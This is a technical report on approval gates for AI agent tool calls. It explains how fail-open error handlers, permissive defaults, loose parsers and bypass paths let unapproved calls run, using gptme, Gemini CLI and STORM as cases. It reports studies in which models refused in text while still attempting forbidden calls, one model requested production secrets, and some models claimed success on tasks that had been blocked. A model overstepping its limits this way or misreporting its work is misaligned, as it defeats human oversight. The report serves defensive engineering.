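# Tool calls that run without approval: fail-open errors and unchecked paths in AI agent integrations

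## What a verdict on a tool call is supposed to guarantee

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model produces only text, so it acts by emitting a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The function might send an e-mail, delete a file or pay a customer. The integration, the code that connects the model to its tools, reads the request and starts the function.

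Some of those functions do things that nobody can undo, so many integrations put a check before each call. The check may be a written rule, a second model or a person. In this report, a gate is any such check, and a verdict is its answer on a single call.

A verdict on a tool call offers protection only if it controls what the program does next, and ordinary software defects can prevent that. An error handler may treat a crashed check as approval, a tool may start before the verdict arrives, or a second code path may reach the tool without consulting the gate. In each case, the program runs a call that no gate had accepted. Identifying these calls precisely requires a precise definition of what an accept permits, which we can develop using a single payment as an example.

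### A refund, from proposal to payment

Suppose a customer tells a shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's agent looks up the order and outputs a call to a tool named `issue_refund`, with order number 1042, an amount of $80 and the customer's card as arguments. No money has moved yet, because the call is still just a few lines of data in the program's memory.

The integration passes those lines to the gate. A simple gate compares the amount with a limit and checks that nobody has already refunded the order, while a stricter one refers the call to an employee. The gate then returns a verdict. If the verdict is accept, the integration passes the call to the dispatcher, the part of the program that starts the tool. The tool sends a request to the shop's payment provider, which transfers $80 and returns a confirmation number. The program passes that number back to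 the model, which writes to the customer.

A refund call produces both a confirmation number and a transfer of money. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for checking agents' actions before they run, separates a call's output (the value the tool returns) from its effect (the change in the outside world). It notes that some effects are irreversible and some set off further changes in connected systems. The gate exists to control the effect, which counts as having happened once nobody can withdraw it. If the provider holds refunds for an hour and the shop can cancel in that time, the effect comes at the end of the hour. A program that only keeps the confirmation number from the model does not stop the refund.

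*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar payment. An agent handling claims approves a $4,800 payout under a rule that permits approval below $5,000 without senior review. Before the money goes out, a controller rebuilds the case from its initial state and event log. It checks the approval, the agent's authority, the evidence, the policy version in force and whether anyone could reverse or compensate the payment, and returns "allow" only if every check passes. The paper calls the recorded decision an "approval" and the controller's permission to proceed an "allowance". If an approval is entered on Monday and the payment is due on Tuesday, the controller checks the approval as evidence when it decides whether to allow the payment. In this section, "verdict" means the controller's decision on Tuesday.

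### Five verdicts, of which one runs the tool

Accept means the call may run as it stands, and refuse means it must not run. The other three verdicts postpone the decision. Ask means the user can supply something that is missing, such as confirmation of the card. Defer means someone else must look first or stronger evidence must arrive. Revise means the agent should propose a different call, such as one for $60 because the customer is keeping the lid. Refuse, ask, defer and revise are all non-accept verdicts, and the call must not run under any of them. Implementing defer as "run it and flag it for later" is therefore the same as implementing accept.

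AANA's *Agent Action Contract v1* sets most of this down in a form short enough to work through. AANA is a project that builds a checking layer for agents, and the contract fixes what the calling program must send to the gate: the tool's name, its category (public read, private read, write or unknown), the strongest authorization known so far, the evidence, the area of risk, the arguments, and the verdict that the program itself recommends. Version 1 has four verdicts, in order of strictness:

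```
accept < ask < defer < refuse
```

A tool call executes only if the verdict is "accept". If the program's recommendation is stricter than the gate's own finding, the recommendation applies. An older client that receives a verdict it does not recognise must fail closed, which means blocking or holding the call. AANA's wider result format adds "revise" and "retrieve", which is for fetching missing evidence. Neither executes anything.

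For the refund, the program describes a customer-support write with authorization `user_claimed` (somebody asked, but nobody has verified who) and recommends `accept`. Authorization runs from `none` through `user_claimed`, `authenticated` and `validated` to `confirmed`, and a write may execute only at `confirmed`. The verdict would therefore be `ask`, as it is for the contract's own example of an unconfirmed e-mail with the same fields. The agent then has to get the customer's identity and explicit confirmation and submit the call again.

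The contract's full rule allows execution only when six conditions hold: the gate's decision is "pass", the recommended action is accept, the route in the result is accept, two separate lists of hard blockers are both empty, and schema validation reports no errors. The Python sample further down the same document checks only the route before it sends the e-mail. This shorter check is equivalent to the full rule if AANA's library never returns an accept route together with a blocker, but the contract doesn't guarantee that, and a programmer who copies the sample is relying on it.

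This is one project's design, not a standard. The AANA project warns against describing its software as production-certified, and reports that early versions blocked too much because they interpreted noisy or incomplete schemas too literally. Products differ in how many verdicts they offer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) records plain allow or deny in ChatGPT Actions, and four settings (allow, warn, require step-up, deny) in the administrator controls of the code editor Cursor. Among research designs, *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer for agents, has three verdicts and routes all human involvement through one of them. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents and their guards, also uses three, one of which sends feedback to the agent so that it can try again. These sets of verdicts correspond roughly as follows.

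| Verdict | AANA | Errico | *Faramesh* | Naik and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| accept | accept | allow | permit | pass |
| refuse | refuse | deny | deny | block |
| defer | defer | defer | defer | – |
| ask | ask | step-up | defer | – |
| revise | revise | modify | – | corrective feedback |

The verdicts in the bottom row differ in who rewrites the call. In AANA's scheme, the agent rewrites it and the gate checks it again. In Errico's "modify", the gate rewrites the call and the new version proceeds. This amounts to refusing one call and accepting another, which is harmless as long as the dispatcher runs the rewritten one.

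### The execution rule

Let c be a tool call and t the time at which it runs. The rule that all these designs share, or ought to, is:

```
runs(c, t)  ⇒  there is a time s < t such that
               accepted(c, s)  and  valid(c, s, t)
```

In words: if c runs at t, then at some earlier moment the gate accepted c, and that acceptance still held at t.

The condition s < t rules out tool calls that start before the gate has reached a verdict. Errico asks the same of companies that host agents for others. A hook is customer-supplied code that the agent program runs at a fixed point, here just before each tool call, and it must return its decision before any effect occurs.

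The same c has to appear on both sides of the arrow, so it matters what makes two calls the same. Errico defines an action as a tuple of tool, operation, parameters, identity, accumulated context and timestamp. An accept for refunding $80 to the customer's card therefore does not cover refunding $800, or refunding $80 to a different card. Because the timestamp is part of the tuple, two refunds with identical arguments are separate actions, and each needs its own accept. If the gate changes $80 to $60, the accept applies to the $60 call. A dispatcher that receives this accept but runs the call with the original arguments breaks the rule and pays $20 too much.

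Validity is the least strictly defined term. A valid accept must at least come from the gate and not have been withdrawn since. How long it lasts is a matter of policy. Standing permissions complicate this somewhat. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes Claude Code's "always allow" option and session-wide permissions in GitHub's Copilot CLI, both of which replace many decisions with one grant at the start. These permissions fit the rule if every later call still goes to the gate, which looks up the grant and issues an accept for that call, but not if the grant switches the gate off.

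Under this rule, a tool call may run only if it was accepted, but an accepted call doesn't have to run. A dispatcher that never runs anything therefore satisfies the rule. Because the rule covers only safety, an integration also needs a separate check that accepted refunds get paid.

### Nine possible inputs and two outcomes

The five verdicts are what a gate returns on a good day. It can also crash, take too long, return something that the integration cannot parse, or return nothing. Adding these gives nine possible inputs:

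```
V⁺ = { accept, refuse, defer, ask, revise,
       error, timeout, malformed, missing }
```

Whatever the gate did, the refund either goes out or it does not. An integration therefore computes a total function from V⁺ to { run, do not run }, meaning it has a value for every input. This is easy to overlook because the programmer may have written code for only two or three of the nine inputs. For the others, the value is whatever the program happens to do.

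Here is a version that handles one case explicitly:

```
if verdict == "refuse":
    return "blocked"
issue_refund(order, amount, card)
```

It pays on accept. It also pays on defer, ask and revise, on an empty string, and on "Refuse" with a capital letter. The alternative names the one value that runs:

```
if verdict == "accept":
    issue_refund(order, amount, card)
else:
    return "blocked"
```

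A test suite with one accepted refund and one refused refund passes on both versions. They come apart only on the other inputs. (A crash in the gate may skip both branches, since in most languages an exception jumps to the nearest handler. The function's value at "error" then depends on that handler, which may sit in another file.)

There are 2⁹ = 512 functions from nine inputs to two outcomes. Only two of them never run a call without an accept, and one of those never runs anything, which leaves one correct function. If the gate's supplier later adds a "warn" verdict and nobody updates the integration, the first version above runs the call on a warning and the second blocks it. The word "warn" doesn't establish which behavior was intended, so AANA's requirement to fail closed on unknown values belongs in the specification.

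An integration fails open if it lets a tool call run when the gate hits an error, times out or gives no usable answer, and fails closed if it blocks or holds the call instead. The same integration can fail open on a timeout and closed on a malformed answer, so a claim that a product "fails closed" is incomplete unless it covers each kind of failure.

### Fail-safe defaults, complete mediation and the reference monitor

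The distinction between the two code fragments is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on keeping users of shared computers out of each other's data, gives eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The mechanism denies access by default and identifies the conditions for granting it.

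Their argument depends on which mistakes people notice. An error in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to make it refuse something it should have allowed, and somebody complains. An error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to make it allow something it should have refused, which nobody sees in normal use. With the refund, likewise, a customer whose legitimate refund is stuck will write again within days, while a customer who received money by mistake may never write at all. Saltzer and Schroeder had access lists in mind, not gates that time out, but they applied the principle to a mechanism's implementation as well as its outward behaviour, so it also covers the `else` branch.

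Another of the eight is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, this means that every route to an effect must pass through the gate. The function on V⁺ applies only to calls that reach it. A bypass path, a route by which a tool can run without consulting the gate, never evaluates the function, so improving the `else` branch will not help. Saltzer and Schroeder extended the requirement beyond normal operation to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They also distrusted any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in between, which is the problem with "always allow". They regarded the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A violation is a reason to review the design carefully, and the review may find that the violation does not matter.

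Complete mediation has a close ancestor in a report for the US Air Force. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered machines shared by users with different clearances, any of whom might be hostile, and proposed the reference monitor. Under this concept a mechanism checks every reference that a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of authorized types of reference. Anderson set three requirements for any implementation:

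- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

The second requirement also affects programs that bypass the check. Anderson wrote that if the check does not apply to some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to test. By this reasoning, if the shop runs a nightly script that retries failed refunds by calling `issue_refund` directly, the script is part of the gate and must meet the same standards.

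Anderson's example of a failure was the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the program relied on the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended. Even if one counts the supervisor itself as the checking mechanism, it was far too large to test completely, at between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions including its supporting software.

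The third requirement is hard to meet for agents, because the gate may be a language model or an employee with a queue of requests, and nobody can test either exhaustively. The enforcing part can be tested exhaustively if it lives in one place, apart from the judging, because it is a function with only nine inputs and two outcomes. The code that classifies arbitrary bad answers as "malformed" has endless possible inputs and needs its own tests. Anderson's concept offers little help with a gate that is temporarily down, because it rests on the assumptions that users have proved who they are and that the hardware works or tolerates faults.

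### Wrong verdicts and unenforced verdicts

Suppose the shop refunded order 1042 last week, but the gate has an old record and accepts a second refund, which the dispatcher pays. The execution rule holds and every part of the integration works, but the shop loses $80 because the verdict was wrong. Now suppose the gate has the right record and refuses the refund, but the integration compares the gate's answer with a misspelled word and pays anyway. In this case the verdict was right, but the integration didn't enforce it. The rest of this report is about unenforced verdicts.

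Wrong verdicts and unenforced verdicts need very different repairs. A wrong verdict needs better rules, fresher data or a better judge. Sometimes the check has to consider several calls together. In Errico's standard example, an agent reads customer records and then emails an outside address. Each call is acceptable alone, but together they leak data. Even a perfect judge would not fix an unenforced verdict, which requires a change to the program.

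Most published figures on guards measure how well they judge calls. Naik and colleagues tested agents on 580 scenarios and built three guards that inspect each proposed call before it runs, checking its arguments, its relevance, and whether the agent has skipped a tool it needed. The guards recovered 19.9% of failures with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and beat a defence written into the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) by 2.8 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. These figures are useful for choosing a guard, but they carry over to another product only if its integration stops the calls that the guard blocks. A benchmark run on its builders' own integration cannot establish that.

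### A refusal in words does not stop a call

A model can also decline a request on its own, with no gate involved, but its refusal is text for the customer, which the dispatcher does not process. If the model writes "I'm not able to process this refund" and also emits a well-formed call to `issue_refund`, an integration without a gate will issue the refund.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often a model's final text refused a request when the model had attempted a forbidden tool call. It tested six models with mock tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and law, and scored the text and the tool calls separately. Even with system prompts that stressed safety, models did both in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs. With prompts that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5,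 the share was 7.2%.

Cartagena and Teixeira based those figures on text the models wrote after the tool calls, so some of these models may have fetched the data and then declined to pass it on. The mock tools also returned everything unconditionally, without the access controls a real system might have. For a refund, declining after the call would be too late because the money would already have been sent.

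*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched versions of each harmful request, in separate runs, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call in the ordinary tool-enabled version. This shows that good refusal scores in chat are weak evidence of safe tool calls. It does not show a model contradicting itself, because the refusal and the call come from different runs.

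A runtime denial stops a call after the model has emitted it but before the integration runs it. When Cartagena and Teixeira switched on enforcement, the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before (the experiment could have missed a drop smaller than 10 to 13 points), but leaks of personal data into the models' answers fell by 6 to 31 points under the neutral prompt. The benefit came from blocking calls and redacting what tools returned. In one run, Claude identified a manipulation attempt in its reasoning and resolved to follow proper security practice, but still requested four production secrets, on the grounds that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". Enforcement blocked the calls, which would otherwise have succeeded.

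The model's account of events can also be wrong after a denial. Cartagena and Teixeira mention that some models reported success on tasks the enforcement layer had blocked, though this is a preliminary observation that they did not measure. A customer could then read that a refund is on its way when no money has moved.

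## Errors and unreadable answers that count as approval

An approval gate that crashes or returns an empty string has not approved the tool call. The call, such as a refund, can still run if code between the gate and the dispatcher turns the failure into an approval. For example, an exception handler may return "yes" when the request to the gate fails, a default value may replace a missing verdict, or a parser may look for the word "refuse" and treat every other answer as approval.

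Programmers write lines like these to keep a program running after an error, which is the right choice in most of a program. If a shop's website cannot load a customer's photograph, for example, it can show a grey circle instead. But if a program continues without an approval verdict, it may send $80 to someone who should not receive it.

### The refund under a faulty and a repaired check

The following function contains all three defects. `ask_gate` sends the proposed call to the gate and returns the reply as a set of named fields.

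```
function gate_accepts(call):
    try:
        reply   = ask_gate(call)
        verdict = reply.get("verdict", default = "accept")
        return not verdict.starts_with("refuse")
    on any exception:
        log("gate unavailable, continuing")
        return true
```

The integration pays if the function returns true:

```
if gate_accepts(call):
    issue_refund(order, amount, card)
else:
    return "blocked"
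```

The repaired function has no default, tests for "accept" instead of "refuse", and returns false from the handler. If the reply has no field named "verdict", the lookup raises an exception.

```
function gate_accepts(call):
    try:
        reply = ask_gate(call)
        return reply["verdict"] == "accept"
    on any exception:
        log("no usable verdict, call blocked")
        return false
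```

Now send the refund for order 1042 through both. The shop already refunded this order last week, so a working gate would refuse.

| What the integration receives | Faulty check | Repaired check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| verdict "refuse" | blocks | blocks |
| verdict "Refuse" | pays | blocks |
| verdict "defer" | pays | blocks |
| "refuse", in a field now named "decision" | pays | blocks |
| a verdict field containing null | pays | blocks |
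| half a reply, cut off on the way | pays | blocks |
| nothing before the time limit | pays | blocks |

With the null reply, the default does not apply because the field exists. The prefix test then crashes because the value isn't text, and the handler catches the crash and approves the refund. Fixing only some of these defects may not stop the refund, because another can still approve it. If you fix only the handler, the refund still goes out in the second, third and fourth rows. If you fix the default and the parser but not the handler, it still goes out on the renamed field, the half reply and the timeout.

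The repaired version also keeps `issue_refund` outside the `try` block. A single handler around both the check and the payment could report "blocked" for a refund that the customer has received, because the connection can drop after the provider transfers the money but before the confirmation arrives. An employee who trusts the report may then pay the refund again.

The repaired check fails closed, so while the gate is down it also blocks refunds that customers are owed. Some operators choose to fail open for this reason. That should be a deliberate choice, but the faulty function fails open without anyone having decided that it should.

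### Three handlers in gptme

A bug in gptme, an agent that runs shell commands and edits files, was entirely in the exception handler. Bob (2026) described it in the blog post *Fail-Closed* the day after finding it. Code editors such as Zed can control gptme through the Agent Client Protocol. Before gptme runs a command or writes a file, it sends the editor a permission request and waits for the answer.

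Three code paths made this request, all with the same exception handler. It caught any exception, logged a warning that it was "auto-allowing" the call, and returned true. A network timeout, malformed response or dropped connection therefore counted as permission. If the program answering the requests went down, gptme would keep running with every command approved, and the user would see the difference only in the log.

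The repair, which is change 1750 in gptme's repository, replaced `True` with `False` in the three handlers:

```
  except Exception:
-     return True
+     return False
```

The same change renamed a test from `test_permission_request_exception_auto_allows` to a name ending in `denies`. So the project had already tested what happens when a permission request fails, but the test passed only if the call went through. Correcting the handler earlier would have made the test suite fail. Good test coverage doesn't protect against a fail-open error if the person writing the tests copied the expected result from the code.

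gptme still runs tool calls without approval when the user has not connected it to an editor through the protocol, because there is nobody to ask. Bob presents this as backward compatibility, which is defensible because these users never had an approval gate. But the fix now depends on distinguishing a gate that was never configured from one that is configured but unreachable. If a later change cleared the connection object when a connection dropped, the two states would look the same, and the second request after an outage would run without approval.

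Bob's post recommends searching permission code for `except.*return True`. The standard `grep` tool matches one line at a time, so this search would have missed the gptme bug that prompted the advice, where a log message separated the `except` line from the `return True` line. The post also recommends searching log messages for "auto-allow", which would have found the bug. Neither search finds a permissive default or a loose parser.

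The post documents a defect in code but doesn't mention any incident in which a command ran because of it. Its claim that most agent frameworks contain the same bug is a guess.

### Contracts at 496 model calls

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader survey of call sites, the places where a program builds a request, sends it to a model and acts on the reply. It covers 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, with 13.4 million lines of code in total. Automated analysis produced 1,226 candidates, of which 496 were distinct call sites.

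Agents call models to act as gates, but also to choose the next tool, write code or summarize a conversation. Only 72 of the 917 outputs the study tracked were classifications or scores that determine what the program does next, and these came from 50 call sites in 17 of the agents. The study's overall figures therefore describe how programs handle model replies in general, and only a small part of those replies come from gates.

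For each site, Weng and colleagues wanted to compare the checks that exist with the checks that should exist. A missing check leaves no trace in the code, and an analyst who reads the code first tends to overlook the checks it lacks. So the researchers reconstructed two contracts separately. They define a contract as the list of conditions that the surrounding program must ensure before the call (the input is present), in the prompt (the request states which answers are permitted) and after the reply (the chosen tool is one that the program offered).

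Four AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, divided the work:

- One read the code and described what the call must achieve, leaving out the existing prompt format, parser and guards.
- One saw only that description and derived the expected contract. It could include a condition only if it could give a concrete failure that would occur without it, and only if the condition rejected no legitimate behaviour.
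- One saw only the source code and listed the conditions that the code enforces.
- One compared the two lists.

The comparison gave each expected condition one of five ratings. "Satisfied" means the code enforces the condition on all paths, at the right moment and strongly enough. "Partial" means the code covers only some values or paths. "Misplaced" means the check comes too late or is too weak. "Missing" means nothing in the code corresponds to the condition, and "conflicting" means the code permits what the condition forbids. For the faulty refund check, the description might read "decide whether the shop should pay this refund", and one expected condition would be that an unreadable answer must not lead to payment. This condition would be rated "conflicting" because of the handler that returns true.

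Three of the study's authors reviewed the output of every automated step, in full or on a sample, and made 17,428 judgments. Those judging the descriptions and expected contracts had no access to the code. Agreement was between 0.91 and 0.99 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance. Cohen's kappa, a more common measure of the same thing, was much lower at some steps, including 0.33 on whether a description was free of implementation details. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every item gets the same label, as happened here, but the low values also suggest that the reviewers agreed less well about which few descriptions were faulty. This appears to have had little effect on the results, since the share of unmet conditions moved by less than one percentage point when Weng and colleagues left out the 48 descriptions that reviewers had flagged.

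### Many checks and few complete contracts

The code checks something both before and after the call at 82% of the call sites. Of the 492 sites with expected conditions to judge, 26 (5.3%) satisfy the whole contract, and the median site satisfies a third of it. Among sites whose output decides what the program does next, 91% have checks on both sides of the call, but 5.8% satisfy the whole contract.

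The 5.3% sounds worse than it is, because one unmet condition is enough to fail a site. Across the study, the code left 63% of the 2,699 expected conditions unmet or only partly met, and a typical unit of analysis had four of them. If each condition held independently with probability 0.37, all four would hold with probability

```
0.37⁴ ≈ 0.019
```

or about 2% of the time. A figure of 5.3% is thus roughly what the 63% already implies. The 63% is itself mostly made up of partial coverage (39% of all expected conditions), with 15% missing, 5% conflicting and 4% misplaced.

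The figures on replies are more relevant to gates. Programs use code to enforce 97% of the conditions they place on replies, rather than only requesting them in the prompt. Yet 72% of the conditions that replies ought to meet have a gap, the highest rate of the three phases. Programs often check replies, but they check whether a reply parses more often than whether its content is acceptable.

Weng and colleagues found that the most common code after the call was extraction and normalization, which strips a reply down to its usable part (557 conditions), followed by error handling and retries (479). Another 114 conditions checked that a value belonged to a permitted set or range. Most of this code exists to recover from a bad reply, and the program needs a fallback value for when recovery fails.

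These findings depend on a norm that a model derived and the researchers reviewed, so another team would draw up slightly different contracts. The study covers only open-source agents, and one version of each.

### Fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 agents

Weng and colleagues sorted the 1,697 gaps by cause and found that ten recurring patterns covered 99% of them. One is fail-open handling, where the program should reject an invalid reply under the contract but uses a default instead. This pattern accounts for 146 gaps (about 9%) at 128 call sites (a quarter of the sites) in 30 agents.

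Fail-open handling accounts for a much larger share of the worst-rated conditions. Of the 130 rated "conflicting", 57 (44%) came from it. This makes sense, since a handler that substitutes an approval produces the result the condition rules out, rather than just leaving the condition unchecked.

The category is wider than "fail open" as defined for tool calls, though, because it covers any default that replaces an invalid reply, whatever the default does. In the study's example, JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, makes no tool call when the model's reply lacks the word "yes". Treating an invalid reply as an answer is a defect, but in this case no tool runs. The 146 gaps are therefore an upper bound on the places in these agents where such a default could start a tool, and the true number may be much lower.

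### Gemini CLI's policy enforcer

One case that does involve a tool call is in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. It has an optional policy enforcer, which uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model's answer must be to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. Weng and colleagues counted six paths by which the enforcer can return a result, five of which allow the call.

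This sketch keeps four of the six:

```
function enforce(call):
    policy = policy_for(call.tool) or EMPTY_POLICY
    try:
        reply = ask_model(policy, call)
    on request failure:
        return ALLOW
    if reply is empty:
        return ALLOW
    if reply does not parse:
        return ALLOW
    return reply.decision      # allow, deny or ask the user
```

Only the last line can stop a call, and the program reaches it only if the request succeeds and the reply parses. If a tool has no policy, the first line supplies an empty one, so the model has no rules to check the call against.

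Two other guards stand further along the same route, and both fail closed: if a checker throws an exception, they block the call. Neither can fire on an enforcer failure, because the enforcer has already turned it into an ordinary ALLOW. The previous section described an integration as a function from nine inputs to two outcomes. Here there are two functions in a row. Let f be the enforcer's treatment of what comes back from the model, and g a later guard:

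```
f(error)  = accept
g(error)  = do not run
g(accept) = run

g(f(error)) = g(accept) = run
```

The guard has the right rule for errors, but no error ever reaches it. Rewriting g would not help, because it receives the same value whether the model approved the call or returned no answer. Any guard that blocked the unanswered calls would also block every approved one. The fix has to go in the enforcer, which could let the exception through or return a distinct value for "no decision". Weng and colleagues similarly recommend that maintainers of agent frameworks make parsers raise an error when they fail and make guards return an explicit denial that later code can recognize.

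How much this exposes a user depends on the rest of the configuration. Gemini CLI's settings page lists the enforcer, a model-based checker, as off by default and describes it as an additional layer of protection. The default approval mode asks the user to approve tool use, so a tool doesn't always run unseen when the enforcer returns ALLOW. The most exposed users are those who turned the enforcer on and rely on it instead of approval prompts.

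Google chose the opposite default elsewhere in the same product. Gemini CLI's *Policy engine* documentation describes written rules with the same three outcomes. When a rule requires the user's confirmation but no user is present, the engine denies the call, whereas the other component approves the call if no model is available.

There is no public sign that Google has changed the enforcer. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the project's announcements, covers releases from August to version 0.64.0 of 14 October, and none of the entries mentions a fix. The closest is in version 0.59.0, which made workspace trust fail closed, but that setting governs which folders the agent trusts. Such release notes are mostly one-line change titles, so a fix could be listed under another name. The defect may still be there, and anyone who relies on the enforcer should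 check the current code.

### STORM's test for "No"

STORM, a program that researches a topic and writes an encyclopedia-style article about it, has a gate in front of the topic instead of a tool call. It asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate. The prompt requests either "Yes." or "No." followed by the number of a reason. The code then makes one test:

```
if reply.starts_with("No"):
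    reject the topic
...
return "Approved"
```

Weng and colleagues point out that any reply that does not begin with "No" approves the topic, including a lowercase "no". A stricter test would approve the topic only if the reply exactly matched the answer the prompt asked for.

| Model's reply | Test for a leading "No" | Test for exactly "Yes." |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes. | approves | approves |
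| No. The input violates reason 1 | rejects | rejects |
| no | approves | rejects |
| The answer is No. | approves | rejects |
| I can't help with that. | approves | rejects |
| (empty) | approves | rejects |
| Not a problem at all. | rejects | rejects |
| Yes | approves | rejects |

The last row shows the drawback of the exact test, which rejects a harmless topic because of a missing full stop. A short list of accepted spellings would fix that. The user would also notice a wrong refusal at once and complain, whereas a wrong approval can go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder relied on this difference when they argued for denying by default.

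The refusal in the fifth row is the most troubling of these replies. Models tend to decline requests that look harmful, so a model is most likely to answer "I can't help with that" on the topics the gate is meant to block. This parser error therefore lets through a higher share of harmful topics than a random error would.

STORM also has an exception handler, which returns a rejection when a request fails. The programmer chose the safe result for that case but let an unreadable reply fall through to "Approved" a line later.

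Weng and colleagues examined STORM at a single commit, so their finding establishes the defect only in that version. They do not report whether the maintainers have since repaired it.

A related accident occurred during testing of Codewhale, a coding agent that looks for a particular marker anywhere in the model's reply and runs the text that follows it as Python. In one run, the model declined the request and mentioned the marker while explaining why, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation.

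### How many of the 146 gaps an attack could use

A defect in a handler does harm only if something triggers it and a tool then acts on the result. Weng and colleagues checked this by hand for all 1,697 gaps. They called a gap exploitable if they could show that the defect existed, a real entry point reached it, an attacker's text or a model's mistake could produce a bad value, and the code receiving that value acted on it without another check. They found 290 exploitable gaps (17%), including 23 of the 146 fail-open gaps.

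They then asked whether the missing condition mattered to the attack. For each exploitable gap, they assumed that the code enforced the condition and followed the chain again. Among the 23 fail-open gaps, enforcement broke the chain in none and narrowed it in one. In the other 22, the attack would work just as well. For instance, rejecting empty replies does not stop a harmful reply that contains text. Enforcement made much more difference for another of the ten patterns, in which a program runs a proposed action without checking that it was among those on offer. It broke the chain in 19 of that pattern's 26 exploitable gaps and narrowed it in 4.

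The study shows that fail-open handling is common in popular agents, but not that fixing it would have stopped any of the traced attacks.

However, the screening covered bad replies, not gates that stop working, so it does not show that fail-open handling is harmless. A bad value had to come from an attacker's text or a model's error, so network outages did not count. The rules also excluded defects in a parsing or retry layer that all of a call's outputs share, which is a natural place for a permissive handler, and defects that need a non-default setting. The Gemini CLI enforcer is off by default, so the rule on settings would exclude it however badly it handled errors. The gptme bug was also out of scope, because a permission request to an editor is not a call to a model.

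The study's results on repairs need the same caution because they provide almost no evidence about how well repairs to fail-open handlers work in practice. Of the 114 gaps whose repair broke or narrowed a chain, only one was a case of fail-open handling. Weng and colleagues grouped the 114 gaps into 60 mechanisms and triggered 38 of them, 36 with a real model. They wrote a patch for each of the 38, between 1 and 366 lines long, and every patch stopped the original attack. For 23 of the 38, they found no variant or neighbouring route that still worked.

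## Whether to block or allow when the check is unavailable

An operator who removes an accidental fail-open handler still has to decide what the program should do while the gate is down. Suppose the shop's refund gate loses its database connection for ten minutes, during which the agent proposes six refunds. Without the gate, the integration can't separate the refunds that customers are owed from the rest, so it can only pay all six or hold back all six.

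### The case for letting calls run

The argument for failing open is that most calls are legitimate, so blocking them all during an outage mostly stops work that somebody needed. On a forum for Istio, which manages network traffic between programs, an operator complained in *RBAC Fails closed if service related to envoyExtAuthHttp is deleted* that one accidental deletion or misspelled name stops all traffic. In *Agent Shell hard-locks*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that a fault in the editor kept hooks from starting. Because the user had set the hook on shell commands to fail closed, the agent could not run shell commands, often for minutes.

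Cursor fails open by default. A hook's exit code of 0 means it succeeded, 2 blocks the action, and any other code lets the action proceed. Users can change this default with the `failClosed` setting, which an integration published by cdot65 deliberately leaves at false.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, made the same choice for gates they wrote themselves. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and can change their bookings. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues put four gates in front of these tools. Each gate is a short program that compares the proposed call with the database and allows or rejects it. If a gate raises an exception, the test program records the error and runs the original call. They did this so that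 bugs in the gates would not cause new false blocks.

Reddy and colleagues ran 50 tasks five times each, with and without gates that fail open. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% without gates to 42.0% with them. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain (30.8% to 43.1%), so gates that fail open can still be well worth having. The experiment doesn't establish that failing open was the better choice, because it didn't test a fail-closed version. Reddy and colleagues also don't report how often a gate raised an exception. If none ever did, the two defaults would have behaved identically. An absence of exceptions is plausible for small functions that read local data, but much less plausible for a gate that calls a model over a network.

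The scoring would also hide most of the difference between a forbidden booking change and a needless block. Each run either succeeds or fails, so each mistake can cause at most one failed run. In a real business, one may cost a hundred times as much as the other.

Reddy and colleagues found evidence that false blocks hurt. Their gate on baggage changes blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly, and success rose when they removed it from a set of five gates. But failing open on exceptions would not prevent these false blocks, because the gate was working normally and returned wrong verdicts.

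### The case for blocking

GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature for agents that work on software projects, takes the opposite approach. Administrators set each tool to "Always Allow", "Always Ask" or "Always Deny". If the service that looks up these rules has a persistent error, the agent receives no tools.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a design that checks developers' prompts to coding agents for confidential data. It blocks the prompt if its classifier takes more than 10 seconds, fails, or returns an unrecognized answer, because a missed detection exposes data irreversibly, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. A reply to *beforeShellExecution hook*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, also called failing open "the wrong default" for security hooks.

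A system that fails closed on errors still needs a default for lookups that succeed but find no rule. GitLab's documentation gives this default as "Always Allow" when nobody has configured a rule at any level. However, a table on the same page lists "Always Ask" as the default for tools that write or delete. The page doesn't explain how the two fit together, so an administrator would do well to set those tools explicitly.

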